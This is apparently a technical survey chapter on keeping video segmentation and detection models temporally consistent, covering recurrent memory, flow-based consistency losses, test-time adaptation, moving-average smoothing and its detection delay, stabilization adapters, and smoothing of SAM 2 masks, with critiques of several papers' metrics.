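Some video models keep working on videos far longer than their training clips. In *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained a gated video encoder on four input frames at a time and ran it on much longer videos without instability. When they used its features to carry object masks through DAVIS videos for up to 80 frames, accuracy fell over time, but more slowly than with the other encoders they tested. *Stable3R* (2026) reports accurate 3D reconstruction of long sequences after training on at most 24 frames.

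### A gated memory for segmentation

*LVMT* (Norouzi, Cavagnero et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence about labels. It studies segmentation and tracking under heavy occlusion and starts from PMT, a fast model that represents each object by a list of numbers called a query. For each new frame, PMT passes the previous query through a fixed linear layer and adds a learned starting query that doesn't depend on the video.

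This resembles the one-number update with a constant input. With a feedback of 0.9 and a constant of 1, the state moves toward 10 from any starting value. If an object is hidden and the frames add no information about it, its query could similarly lose the information that distinguished the object from others. The comparison is approximate because the real model has further layers between updates, but Norouzi and colleagues expected the same kind of dilution.

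With a GRU in place of the fixed update, average precision over whole tracks rose from 51.8 to 54.2 on OVIS, a set of crowded videos with many occlusions. The model still switched identities often. In the 20 videos with the most switches, objects disappeared for 13 frames on average, while the training clips were only five frames long.

Training on ten-frame clips made the model worse, with a score of 52.3. Training adjusts a model by tracing each error back through earlier frames, and this signal can fade along the way, as a disturbance does in a contraction. Only about 5% of it reached the first of the ten frames. The researchers then split longer clips into five-frame chunks, carrying the state from one chunk to the next but tracing errors back only within each chunk. The score rose to 56.4 with 15-frame clips. The final model made 2,001 identity switches on OVIS, 27% fewer than PMT.

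The gate's average value for an object's query rose when the object became hidden, as intended, but only from about 0.66 to about 0.75. That increase seems too small to explain the improvement alone. If every number in the query kept 75% of its value per frame, only 2% would remain after 13 frames. However, some numbers may have gates much closer to 1, and the new content also depends partly on the old state, so the average gate value probably understates how much information survives.

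Video consistency, which ignores identity, hardly changed on VSPW: over 16 frames, it was 95.3% for the final model and 94.9% for PMT. The weighted average in the GRU keeps the model's state bounded on a video of any length, but about 5.5% of the objects in OVIS were still tracked correctly for less than a fifth of their time in the video.

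## Training a model to agree across frames

A frame-wise model has no memory, but training can still make its outputs steadier. Ordinary training computes the loss on each image separately, so it doesn't reward consistent outputs across neighboring frames. Researchers can add a penalty for disagreement between frames. This penalty is computed only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

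### The basic loss

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Video Segmentation Models with Per-frame Inference*, use a loss that takes five steps:

1. Run the model on frames t and t+1, which gives class probabilities for every pixel in both.
2. Estimate the optical flow between the frames and use it to warp the second prediction back to frame t.
3. Warp the second image in the same way and compare its colors with frame t. Where they differ, something has probably hidden the pixel in one of the frames, so the pixel gets a low weight.
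4. Multiply the difference between the two predictions by this weight and average over all pixels.
5. Add the ordinary accuracy loss on frames that have labels.

Steps 3 and 4 give

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, \hat{q}_i\big), \qquad V_i = e^{-|I_i - \hat{I}_i|}$$

Here N is the number of pixels, qᵢ holds the class probabilities at pixel i in frame t, and q̂ᵢ holds the warped ones from frame t+1. I and Î are the real and warped colors, and V is the occlusion mask. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a pixel is 60% car and 40% road in one frame and the reverse in the next, KL is 0.08. If the probabilities are instead 90% and 10% before reversing, KL is 1.76, so the penalty for a confident flip is over 20 times that for a marginal one.

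Liu and colleagues multiply their penalty on changes between frames by 0.1 before adding it to the accuracy loss. As with any such penalty, the accuracy loss is needed because the model could otherwise minimize the penalty by giving the same output for every frame.

### When the flow or the mask is wrong

Suppose a pole is four pixels wide and the model labels it perfectly in both frames, but the flow is off by one pixel. The warped pole then covers a pixel of background on one side and misses a pixel of the real pole on the other. The loss penalizes both pixels, although the model labeled them correctly. Training can reduce this penalty by blurring the prediction at the edges, which does little harm to a car 100 pixels wide but affects half the width of the pole.

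A missing mask causes errors where one object moves in front of another. Suppose a pedestrian walks across a road at six pixels per frame. In each new frame, her leading edge covers six columns of pixels that showed road in the previous frame. Without a mask, the loss compares "road" with "pedestrian" at these pixels and penalizes the model even if it labeled both frames correctly. The model could reduce the penalty by continuing to label her leading edge as road, and on frames without labels, no accuracy loss penalizes this mistake.

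The color-based mask also assigns some wrong weights. It gives a high weight to a hidden pixel if the object in front has the same color, such as a gray coat in front of gray asphalt. It gives a low weight to a correctly matched pixel if the light changes.

### Early methods and their results

In a method first presented in 2020, Liu and colleagues combined the temporal loss with distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". They used Cityscapes, where only one frame in each 30-frame clip has detailed labels. They trained the teacher with the temporal loss, then used it to label about 20,000 more frames for the student.

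The student also learned to copy how the teacher's outputs relate across frames. For each pair of frames, the researchers computed the similarity between each pixel's prediction in one frame and every pixel's prediction in the other, and penalized the student where its similarities differed from the teacher's. A second penalty compared summaries of longer sequences.

The temporal loss alone raised the student's warped mIoU from 68.50% to 70.46%, about nine tenths of the gain from the full method. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the extra labeled frames, which raised the student's mIoU from 71.57% to 75.90%.

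Consistency can pass from teacher to student almost independently of accuracy. When Liu and colleagues used only the pairwise penalty, the student's warped mIoU was 69.27% with a teacher trained without the temporal loss and 70.10% with a teacher trained with it, although the two students were almost equally accurate. An older single-frame distillation method made a similar student more accurate but less consistent.

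The gains varied widely between models and classes. The full training raised the warped mIoU of harDNet, a fast network, from 53.7% to 70.3%. In an earlier version of the method, the student's consistency rose from 55.5% to 76.4% on trains, but only from 42.6% to 43.9% on poles. Flow errors may partly explain why poles improved so little, since they affect thin objects most in both training and scoring.

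In 2021, Varghese, Gujamagadi and colleagues, in *An Unsupervised Temporal Consistency (TC) Loss*, turned the warped mIoU itself into a loss. The ordinary mIoU changes in jumps as pixels switch class, so training can't follow its slope. They replaced it with a smooth version that uses probabilities:

$$L_{TC} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\sum_i \hat{y}_{i,s}\, y_{i,s}}{\sum_i \big(\hat{y}_{i,s} + y_{i,s} - \hat{y}_{i,s}\, y_{i,s}\big)}$$

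S is the number of classes, y is the probability of class s at pixel i in the current frame, and ŷ is the corresponding probability warped from the previous frame.

This loss rewards confidence as well as agreement. If a model with two classes gives every pixel probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in both frames, the predictions agree perfectly, but the loss is about 0.66. It reaches zero only when the probabilities are 1 and 0. Higher confidence reduces flicker near the decision threshold, but the loss rewards it even when the label is wrong.

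Varghese and colleagues fine-tuned two networks on 2,300 unlabeled frames and the labeled Cityscapes images, then tested consistency on 200 frames from another drive. Both networks became more consistent but less accurate, and DeepLabv3+'s mIoU fell by nearly seven points. Their loss function has no occlusion mask, which may have contributed to the drop, but a version of Liu and colleagues' loss, which has a mask, also lowered DeepLabv3+'s mIoU, by about four points.

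On synthetic video, where accuracy and consistency could be measured on the same frames, accuracy rose instead. DeepLabv3+ gained 2.19 points of mIoU but only 0.21 points of consistency. The Cityscapes results therefore don't show that a model must lose accuracy to become more consistent.

Of the two flow methods compared for training, the better one had about half the other's error when used to predict the next image. With HRNetV2, training with the better method raised consistency by 4.25 points and lowered accuracy by 1.33 points, while training with the other raised consistency by 3.81 points and lowered accuracy by 1.61 points. Most of the gain in consistency therefore remained despite moderate flow errors.

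Azulay and colleagues needed no video labels. They started with DeepLabV3, trained on still images, and added a decoder. The decoder takes seven frames with their original masks and outputs corrections to all seven masks. The training loss penalizes disagreement between every pair of frames after warping. A second term penalizes departures from the original masks, which keeps the decoder from making every mask empty.

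On the DAVIS clips, inconsistency fell by 62%, while recall, the share of true object pixels that the model finds, fell by less than one point. Recall doesn't penalize masks that spill onto the background, so accuracy could have fallen by more than that. The inconsistency measure is also nearly the same as the training loss. The masks improved by only about 4% on the smoothness measure, which training didn't target.

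| Method and network | Extra video for training | Accuracy | Consistency measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PSPNet18 | About 20,000 frames labeled by the teacher | mIoU 69.79% → 75.90% | Warped mIoU 68.50% → 70.67% |
| Varghese and colleagues, HRNetV2 | 2,300 unlabeled frames | mIoU 74.07% → 72.74% | Warped mIoU 64.05% → 68.30% |
| Varghese and colleagues, DeepLabv3+ | 2,300 unlabeled frames | mIoU 69.06% → 62.20% | Warped mIoU 65.08% → 67.86% |
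| Azulay and colleagues, DeepLabV3 | Unlabeled clips | Recall 0.839 → 0.831 | Inconsistency 0.245 → 0.093 (lower is better) |

Azulay and colleagues' model is too slow for live video. They suggest using it to label videos for training a faster student model.

### Penalizing changes only where the true label stays the same

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid optical flow in *Time2General* by using labels to decide which changes to penalize. They wanted a model trained on one set of driving videos to stay accurate and consistent on others without further training. Snow or fog can corrupt flow estimates, and video from another source may have a different frame rate.

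The loss compares the class probabilities p at the same pixel u in two frames:

$$\delta_t^{(s)}(u) = \big\|p_{t+2^s}(u) - p_t(u)\big\|_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. The frames are 1, 2, 4 or more steps apart, depending on s. The method keeps only pixels whose true label y is the same in both frames, discards the largest 20% of the differences, and averages the rest:

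$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} 0.5^s \cdot \mathrm{TrimMean}_{0.2}\Big\{\delta_t^{(s)}(u) : y_t(u) = y_{t+2^s}(u)\Big\}$$

The set 𝒮 contains the step sizes for which at least one pixel qualifies. The factor 0.5ˢ gives less weight to frames that are farther apart.

The loss excludes pixels whose true label changes, as when a car drives onto a patch of road. A perfect model therefore has a loss of zero, whereas a penalty on every change would penalize its correct changes too. No weight on this loss could make an unchanging output score better than a correct one. But the method needs labels for both frames, so it can't use unlabeled video.

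Discarding the largest differences reduces the effect of noisy labels near object edges, but it can also exclude the worst flicker. If eight stable pixels change by 0.1 and two others change by 1.5, trimming those two lowers the mean from 0.38 to 0.1, and the pixels that flickered most no longer affect the loss. Trimming made little difference on CamVid, where video consistency over eight frames was 94.14% without it and 94.56% with it.

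To test the loss separately, Chen and colleagues added it to three image segmentation models designed for unfamiliar scenes. They trained the models on KITTI-360, a set of driving videos, and tested them on two others. The table gives mIoU and video consistency over eight frames, in percent, before and after adding the loss.

| Model | CamVid mIoU | CamVid consistency | ApolloScape mIoU | ApolloScape consistency |
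|---|---|---|---|---|
| REIN | 41.19 → 60.17 | 84.03 → 93.79 | 38.92 → 40.53 | 81.84 → 90.60 |
| FADA | 55.51 → 67.15 | 83.07 → 93.00 | 44.42 → 48.77 | 81.42 → 90.31 |
| DepthForge | 51.28 → 66.93 | 84.65 → 93.76 | 43.87 → 48.63 | 82.90 → 91.07 |
| Time2General (complete) | 72.09 | 94.56 | 50.51 | 91.73 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 10 points in every case. On both datasets, the loss alone gives about nine tenths of the complete model's gain in consistency over DepthForge, Chen and colleagues' baseline. The complete model also has a decoder that combines several frames and trains on clips whose frames are 5 to 40 frames apart in the original video. These additions matter more for accuracy.

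The accuracy gains from the loss are harder to explain because they vary widely. REIN gained 19 points on CamVid but fewer than 2 on ApolloScape. Chen and colleagues suggest that the loss helps models generalize instead of just smoothing their outputs, but how much it helps depends on the test footage.

After training on KITTI-360, the complete model also did better than earlier methods on Cityscapes. The gain was small in clear weather, where its consistency was 88.87%, against 87.56% for the best earlier method. In simulated bad weather, the averages were 72.52% and 64.98%. The model did very poorly in frost, with a consistency of only 41.25% and an mIoU of 32.25%, while its consistency in snow was 83.31%. These Cityscapes scores are approximate because the clips have few labels and the researchers had to identify unchanging pixels by their brightness.

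When Chen and colleagues trained their model on ApolloScape and tested it on KITTI-360, it beat the best earlier method by only 0.25 points in consistency. The model also processes a long video as clips that don't overlap, so it has no direct way to keep labels steady from one clip to the next. They acknowledge that streaming video remains difficult.

### Learning consistency from other tasks

The unified model that Sun and colleagues presented in July 2026 learns some of its consistency on one task from other tasks. It predicts eight properties of each pixel, including depth, surface direction, semantic class and albedo (a surface's color without the effects of light). Few datasets have labels for all eight, and for several properties the researchers had labels only for still images.

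They first trained a specialist network for each property on its own data, starting from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then trained one shared network to reproduce the internal outputs of all eight specialists. If l is a specialist's output and l̂ the shared network's version of it, the temporal part of the loss is

$$\Big\|\big[(\hat{l}_{t+1} - \hat{l}_t) - (l_{t+1} - l_t)\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\|l_{t+1} - l_t\| < \varepsilon\}\Big\|$$

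This loss trains the shared network's output to change by the same amount as the specialist's, rather than to stay constant. The last factor is 1 where the specialist's output changes by less than ε and 0 elsewhere, so the loss excludes fast-changing regions. The specialist's small flickers remain in the target, so the shared network could learn to copy them.

At inference, the model also uses features from 16 earlier frames. Sun and colleagues tested this memory and the video training separately. The table shows the percentage of stable pixels, measured over 16 frames for surface direction and albedo and over four frames for semantic class.

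| Version | Surface direction | Albedo | Semantic class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.6 | 65.0 | 85.9 |
| Video training only | 68.5 | 67.1 | 86.5 |
| Memory only | 72.7 | 70.7 | 89.1 |
| Both | 75.8 | 73.7 | 90.3 |

Video training made albedo more stable even though the albedo labels came entirely from still images, so some consistency transfers between tasks. But for all three properties in the table, memory helped more than training did. The shared network was also more consistent on albedo than the albedo specialist, at 73.7% against 70.1%.

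The shared network did worse on semantic segmentation, where the specialist was more consistent (93.8% against 90.3%) and much more accurate on Cityscapes (64.1% mIoU against 37.8%). Retraining only the shared network's output layers for segmentation raised its mIoU to 58.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the imitation loss, which may remove fine detail that segmentation needs. Unlike the Time2General loss, video training did not generally improve accuracy, and object boundary detection on street scenes got worse.

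### Learning during use

A model can also train while it processes a video. *AuxAdapt* (Zhang, Borse and colleagues, 2022) adds a small auxiliary network to an existing segmentation model, whose weights stay fixed. For each frame, the method adds the two networks' scores and gives each pixel the class with the highest total. It then treats these labels as correct and uses them to update the auxiliary network once before the next frame. The method needs no human labels or optical flow.

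Suppose the main network scores a pixel 2.0 for road and 1.9 for sidewalk, and the auxiliary network gives both 0.5. The totals are 2.5 for road and 2.4 for sidewalk, so the update favors road. In the next frame, the auxiliary scores might be 0.6 for road and 0.4 for sidewalk. If noise reverses the main network's scores to 1.9 and 2.0, the totals are still 2.5 and 2.4, so the pixel is still labeled road.

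If the pixel really shows sidewalk, the first decision is wrong, and by the same calculation each update makes the error harder to reverse. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as reinforcing the network's "own belief". The fixed main network limits this danger because its scores can outweigh the auxiliary network's once the view is clearer. If the main network later scores sidewalk 3.0 and road 1.5, the error persists only if the auxiliary network scores road more than 1.5 above sidewalk.

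In an example from CamVid, AuxAdapt made the labels considerably more consistent while accuracy stayed close to that of the main network alone. But similar average accuracy doesn't rule out reinforced errors. Suppose two pixels each have the right label in half the frames. If adaptation makes one permanently right and the other permanently wrong, the flicker disappears and average accuracy is still 50%. A better test would measure how long each wrong label lasts with and without adaptation.

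In *Bootstrapping Video Semantic Segmentation Model via Distillation-assisted Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that learning mainly from its own predictions limits how much a model can improve. Their method, DiTTA, uses SAM 2 to follow objects through the first part of a video, such as the first 10%. DiTTA gives each object one class, based on the image model's predictions across all those frames, and trains the image model on the result. The adapted model then processes the rest of the video without SAM 2.

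DiTTA lets clear views of an object correct the label in blurred ones. But SAM 2 supplies only the masks, and the classes still come from the image model. If that model confidently labels a van as a car in most of the early frames, DiTTA will train it to label the van as a car in all of them.

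## Smoothing the outputs and features of frame-by-frame models

Engineers can also make a frame-wise model steadier without retraining it, by smoothing its outputs as the video runs. The simplest tool is the exponential moving average (EMA), which mixes each new value with the previous smoothed one:

$$\tilde{z}_t = \beta\, z_t + (1-\beta)\, \tilde{z}_{t-1}$$

Here zₜ is the model's score for frame t, z̃ₜ is the smoothed score, and β is the weight on the new frame, between 0 and 1. The method stores only one extra number per score and never uses later frames.

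### The delay of a moving average

Suppose β is 0.2 and the software outputs an object when its smoothed score is above 0.5. If a car has scored 1 for a long time and the detector then misses it in one frame, the smoothed score falls only to 0.8, so the car stays in the output. It would take four misses in a row to remove it.

New objects take just as long to appear. If a pedestrian steps into view and the model immediately gives her a score of 1, her smoothed scores are 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59, so the output first includes her in the fourth frame. At 30 frames per second, this three-frame delay lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 1.7 meters.

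Smoothing delays detection longer for objects that are hard to see. If the pedestrian scores only 0.6 in each frame, her smoothed score doesn't pass 0.5 until the ninth frame, after the car has traveled 4.4 meters. Without smoothing, the detector would have reported her at once. Even after her smoothed score has risen to about 0.6, a single complete miss would lower it to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the detector would stop reporting her.

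*InsertAnything* (2026) derives formulas for this trade-off. It smooths the force readings of a robot that inserts parts, but the same formulas apply to detection scores. If the noise is independent between frames, smoothing multiplies its variance by β/(2 − β). The evidence in the smoothed score is on average (1 − β)/β frames old. The last two columns below assume a new object that scores 1, a threshold of 0.5 and 30 frames per second.

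| Weight on the new frame | Noise variance that remains | Average age of the evidence | First frame that includes a new object | Travel during the delay at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1 frame | 2nd | 0.6 m |
| 0.2 | 1/9 | 4 frames | 4th | 1.7 m |
| 0.1 | 1/19 | 9 frames | 7th | 3.3 m |

Real disturbances often last for several frames, so the errors they cause aren't independent from frame to frame. If motion blur lowers a score for ten frames in a row, averaging over four or five frames removes little of the error.

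Smoothing a mask pixel by pixel can also erase moving objects. A ball 18 pixels wide that moves 6 pixels per frame covers any one pixel for at most three frames. With β at 0.2, the smoothed score there peaks at 0.49, so the ball never appears in the output.

Averaging over a window of frames can also use evidence from later frames, but doing so delays the output. The people tracker in *LAMP* (2026) processes overlapping windows of T frames, so it produces T estimates of each person's pose at each moment. Averaging all of them delays the output by up to T − 1 frames, and an operator can shorten the delay by averaging fewer.

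Another option is to vary the weight on the new frame. *RayMap3R* (2026) smooths estimates of a camera's motion, and lowers this weight when the motion accelerates sharply and the model's internal state also changes a lot. Fast motion at constant speed has little acceleration, so the method leaves it almost unsmoothed. However, a real swerve could meet both conditions, and the method would then smooth it heavily as if it were an error.

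### Why accuracy scores hide the delay

Average precision treats each frame separately, so it can't show how late a detector first reports an object. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) proposed measuring this delay directly.

Their metric defines delay as the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection, capped at 30. A detector could get zero delay by putting boxes everywhere, so they measure delay at six fixed rates of false boxes. They convert each mean delay D into a detection probability, 1/(D + 1), average the six probabilities, and convert the result back into frames. This gives more weight to the difference between zero frames and one than between 14 and 15.

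To test the metric, Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from a standard detector's output. The average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, while mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. They also tested a video detector that runs its full network on every tenth frame and carries the features forward to the frames in between. It was more accurate than an image detector given half the usual training (0.613 vs. 0.567) but slightly slower to report new objects (11.6 vs. 11.2 frames). Smoothing over time can therefore delay the detection of new objects without lowering the accuracy score.

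### Earlier methods that follow motion or smooth finished video

Feature propagation reduces smearing by moving earlier features along the optical flow before reusing them. It fails where one object uncovers another. If a van drives off and reveals a cyclist, the earlier features at that place describe the van.

*Temporally-Consistent Video Semantic Segmentation with Bidirectional Occlusion-guided Feature Propagation* (Baghbaderani, Li and colleagues, 2024) handles this by propagating features from both directions. The method runs a large network on every fifth frame, called a keyframe. For the frames in between, it warps features forward from the previous keyframe and backward from the next one. A small network uses the flow to estimate where occlusion makes each set unreliable. The method can therefore use features from the next keyframe for the uncovered cyclist. Where both sets are doubtful,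 it relies more on a small network that processes the current frame.

On Cityscapes, this raised DeepLabv3+'s warped mIoU from 76.6% to 84.8% with almost no change in accuracy, and the system ran eight times faster. But the first frame after a keyframe has to wait for the next keyframe, four frames later, which adds almost a quarter of a second of delay at the dataset's 17 frames per second.

Blind video consistency treats the image model as a black box. It takes the original video and the model's flickering output, such as a video colorized frame by frame, and produces a steadier version. Most methods balance closeness to the processed frames against agreement between neighboring output frames after warping. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) trained a recurrent network to do this.

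*Deep Video Prior for Video Consistency and Propagation* (Lei, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses neither optical flow nor a training set. The method trains a new network on a single video to turn each original frame into its processed version. Early in training, the network gives similar outputs for similar image patches, so it reproduces the general effect of the processing before it learns the flicker. Training stops at that point, usually after 25 or 50 passes through the video, because by 500 passes the network has learned the flicker too.

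Their method's warping error averaged 0.176 over 12 editing tasks, compared with 0.186 for the 2018 method and 0.205 for the unsmoothed video. Training took about two seconds per frame, and the researchers later made it almost five times faster. The method isn't suitable for live use because it has to train on the whole video first. *Blind Video Deflickering by Neural Filtering with a Flawed Atlas* (2023) removed the need for a flicker-free original video.

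Lei and colleagues also describe a problem with averaging. If an image model colors a car red in some frames and blue in others, the average is neither color. Their method therefore chooses one version for each pixel and treats the other as an outlier. Labels that alternate between car and truck require a similar choice, and the more frequent label can be wrong.

### Smoothing inside the network

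Dutson and colleagues point out that black-box methods can't smooth the features inside a model. This matters for recognition because the pixels of a moving car change constantly, while a feature that represents "car" should stay nearly the same. In December 2025 they presented modules called stabilization adapters, which smooth both features and outputs.

The adapters' positions depend on the model. In DeepLabv3+, they smooth the input, the output, every layer of a common building block, and three later stages that combine features and assign classes. In the depth estimator Depth Anything v2, they smooth the output and the layers that reassemble and merge features into a depth map.

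The simplest adapter is a moving average with a fixed β. The better version has a small controller network that sets β separately for each feature value in each frame:

$$\beta_{i,t} = \sigma\Big(h_i\big(g(x_t, x_{t-1}),\, z_{i,t},\, \tilde{z}_{i,t-1},\, z_{i,t-1}\big)\Big)$$

A shared network g compares the current frame with the previous one. For each smoothed layer i, a smaller network hᵢ combines this comparison with the layer's current features and its previous features, both smoothed and unsmoothed. The function σ then turns the result into β, a number between 0 and 1. The controller could set β near 1 where a pedestrian has just appeared, which avoids the delay, and near 0 where only noise has changed. Training starts with β at about 0.98, so the adapters have almost no effect at first.

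This version mixes each feature only with the earlier one at the same position. Spatial fusion extends the average to a neighborhood of m positions in the previous smoothed features. For each position, the controller outputs m + 1 weights that add up to 1, one for each neighbor and one for the current feature. If an object moves one position to the right per frame, the controller can put 80% of the weight on the left-hand neighbor and 20% on the current feature, so the average follows the object. The average can't follow an object that moves farther than the neighborhood reaches in a single frame.

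Instead of smoothing a fixed model's features, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) adds one lightweight layer to an image encoder and trains it to make features agree across the frames of a video. A second constraint keeps the features of different videos distinct, because identical features for every frame of every video would agree perfectly but carry no information.

### Tests on image quality

Dutson and colleagues trained the adapters on eight-frame clips with their combined loss for accuracy and stability, which took one to two days on a single graphics card. They first tested image enhancement on Need for Speed, a set of 100 videos at 240 frames per second, holding out 20 for testing. With almost no smoothing, instability (the size of the change between neighboring outputs) was 32.7 and image quality was 30.9 dB. When smoothing cut instability by about a third, to about 22, quality was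 29.3 dB with a fixed moving average on the output, 29.9 dB with a controller, and 31.0 dB with spatial fusion, so only spatial fusion avoided a loss of quality.

When the stability weight λ was set to 8, the output froze, as the paper's theory predicts. An adapter on the output can freeze it just by setting β to zero.

Fixed smoothing of a denoiser's internal features, with β at 0.8, lowered its quality to 25.6 dB, from 36.6 dB without adapters, and more than doubled its instability. This denoiser estimates the noise in each frame and subtracts it. The noise changes from frame to frame, so averaging the estimate with earlier ones leaves much of the noise in the picture. Adapters with a controller avoided the problem by smoothing only the features that change slowly.

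The high frame rate made these tests easier. On the 240-frame videos with moderate noise, spatial fusion lowered the denoiser's instability by 27% and improved quality. On DAVIS, at 24 frames per second, the strongest setting that didn't reduce quality lowered instability by only about 7%. Objects in DAVIS move about ten times as far between frames, often beyond the range of spatial fusion.

### Tests with damaged frames

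The researchers also trained a separate set of adapters for each of five corruptions. In one, each 8-by-8-pixel patch had a 10% chance of turning black. For depth estimation under this corruption, instability fell from 9.89 to 4.73 while the relative error stayed at 0.070. When whole frames were dropped at the same rate, both instability and error fell, the error from 0.065 to 0.050. Under distortion, compression, and black and white specks, the depth maps became steadier but their error rose, from 0.047 to 0.056 in the case of specks.

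The largest loss of quality was in denoising with dropped frames, where instability fell from 113.5 to 20.6 but quality fell from 33.42 to 27.34 dB. Dutson and colleagues call the 33.42 dB figure somewhat deceptive because an average over frames doesn't capture how jarring a sudden black frame is, but that can't be the whole explanation. The unsmoothed denoiser scores 36.6 dB on intact frames, so an average of 33.42 dB implies about 5 dB on the tenth of frames that are missing. Assuming the adapters did at least that well on the missing frames, they must have lowered quality on the intact ones to 30 dB or less.

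The segmentation results are better. In an appendix, the researchers report testing DeepLabv3+ on 47 sequences of game footage, totaling nearly 50,000 frames. On clean video, the adapters that cut label changes by a quarter also raised mIoU slightly, from 0.406 to 0.411. The table gives the results on damaged video, without and with adapters.

| Corruption | mIoU | Pixels that change class per frame |
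|---|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.060 → 0.405 | 45.4% → 6.4% |
| Distortion | 0.377 → 0.403 | 9.0% → 6.4% |
| Dropped frames | 0.369 → 0.406 | 20.9% → 6.3% |
| JPEG compression | 0.109 → 0.337 | 21.6% → 6.6% |
| Black and white specks | 0.051 → 0.399 | 31.2% → 6.5% |

With the adapters, accuracy returned almost to its level on clean video, except under compression. But the adapters were trained on the same kind of damage used in the test, and the original model was not. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from smoothing and how much from training on that damage.

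A test with simulated rain, on two held-out sequences, separates the two for the denoiser.

| Training on rain | Quality | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.43 dB | 151.8 |
| Adapters only | 28.63 dB | 57.9 |
| Original network only | 32.19 dB | 70.8 |
| Both | 32.61 dB | 58.3 |

Retraining the original network accounted for most of the gain in quality and more than half of the drop in instability. Adding adapters made the output even steadier, with little further effect on quality. The results for snow were similar. For networks small enough to retrain, Dutson and colleagues recommend both retraining the network and adding adapters.

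Real video often has several kinds of damage at once. Running two single-purpose sets of adapters in sequence, without further training, usually worked when the second kind of damage didn't hide the first. Quality was 28.4 dB when specks covered a compressed picture, but 25.3 dB when compression had blurred the specks, which makes them harder for the controller to recognize.

### Long videos and real footage

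Spatial fusion performed poorly in denoising under extreme noise, reaching about 22 dB, while the controller without it reached 29 dB. The gap appeared only on sequences of hundreds of frames, where hard edges gradually bled into their surroundings. Unlike the states of the unstable recurrent denoisers, a weighted average can't grow without limit, but it can move information to neighboring pixels in every frame. In a separate comparison, training on 16-frame clips instead of 8-frame ones raised quality from 22.7 to 23.8 dB, which left most of the gap.

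Dutson and colleagues trained the Depth Anything adapters on 40 simulated indoor scenes in which only the camera moved, and the depth results above come from ten other scenes of the same kind. They report some difficulty getting these adapters to work on real video. They suspect that real footage contains slight noise, compression and optical effects that the simulation lacks. The segmentation videos came from a game engine, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to real streets.

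The researchers report accuracy and instability but not delay. A controller that reacts to new objects should keep the delay short, but the mIoU figures aren't enough to confirm this, because in the test by Mao and colleagues, reporting every object five frames late barely changed average precision.

### Smoothing the masks of SAM 2

*Inference-Time Temporal Probability Smoothing for Stable Video Segmentation with SAM2* (Deka, April 2026) applied motion-aware smoothing to SAM 2, a model that already has a memory of earlier frames. After a user clicks one point on an object in the first frame, SAM 2 outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to that object. The edges of its masks often flicker because one click gives the model so little guidance.

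The method warps the previous smoothed probabilities along the optical flow and blends them with SAM 2's new ones. The weight on the new frame at each pixel is

$$K = \frac{Q}{Q + R}$$

Q measures how unreliable the flow is. It is near 0 if a pixel followed forward and then back ends at its starting point, and near 1 if it ends far away. R is the entropy of SAM 2's prediction, which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and close to 0 for a confident prediction. If Q is 0.4, the new frame's weight, K, is 0.88 when SAM 2's probability is 0.99, and 0.37 when it is 0.5. The method limits K to between 0.05 and 0.95.

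This rule can delay corrections. If the flow is nearly perfect, with Q at 0.002, K falls to its minimum of 0.05 even when SAM 2's confidence is 99%. Suppose SAM 2 has missed part of a stationary car and then starts to include it. At that weight, the smoothed mask would include the missing part only in the 14th frame, more than 0.4 seconds late. Flow is usually unreliable where one object uncovers another, so the smoothed mask should include newly uncovered objects sooner.

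Deka tested the method on four videos with 1,358 frames in total. Warped IoU rose from 0.962 to 0.977, and agreement between the outlines of neighboring masks rose from 0.483 to 0.553. A combined stability score rose by 27%, from 0.412 to 0.524. The score for each frame is

$$\text{USS} = 0.4\,\tilde{w} + 0.3\,\tilde{F} + 0.3\,(1 - D)$$

In this formula, w is the warped IoU, F is the agreement between outlines, and D is 1 if the mask is empty and 0 otherwise. The tildes mean that w and F are expressed relative to their median and their spread across the frames.

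This score rewards smoothing itself, because none of its parts compares a mask with the true object. Suppose a fixed camera films a car that drives away while the mask stays on the empty road. The road doesn't move, so warped IoU and outline agreement are both perfect, and the mask is never empty. A mask that correctly follows a running lamb gets a lower outline score, because the lamb's shape changes. The method also blends each mask with the warped previous one before warped IoU measures their overlap, so some improvement is almost automatic.

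The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret because dividing by the spread magnifies small differences. If warped IoU has a median of 0.970 and a spread of 0.010, a rise to 0.980 lifts that part of the score from 0.5 to 0.75. The last part of the score made no difference, since neither version produced an empty mask. The test therefore provides no evidence that smoothing prevents objects from disappearing, although the paper lists this among the problems it addresses.

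In a video of a fast car in the desert, the overlap between neighboring masks, measured without correcting for motion, rose from 0.899 to 0.972. This could mean that the mask's edges jittered less, or that the mask lagged behind the movement of the car and the shaking camera. Only a comparison with the true masks could show which happened, so Deka's claim that the method preserves accuracy rests on visual inspection.

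Deka reports that all the improvements are statistically significant (p < 0.001). With only four videos, the test used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the calculation must have treated the frames as separate observations, even though neighboring frames are far too similar to count as separate. The results also varied widely between videos, with outline agreement rising by 54% for the desert car but falling by 0.5% for a jumping lamb.

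The smoothed masks also don't go back into SAM 2. If its memory switches from one lamb to another in the flock, smoothing can delay the switch in the output by a few frames, but it can't bring the mask back to the first lamb.

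## Tracking objects with a memory of past frames

When SAM 2's mask jumps from one lamb to another, the error is in the model's memory as well as its output. To correct it, engineers have to change what the model stores or how it uses that information.

### One frame through SAM 2

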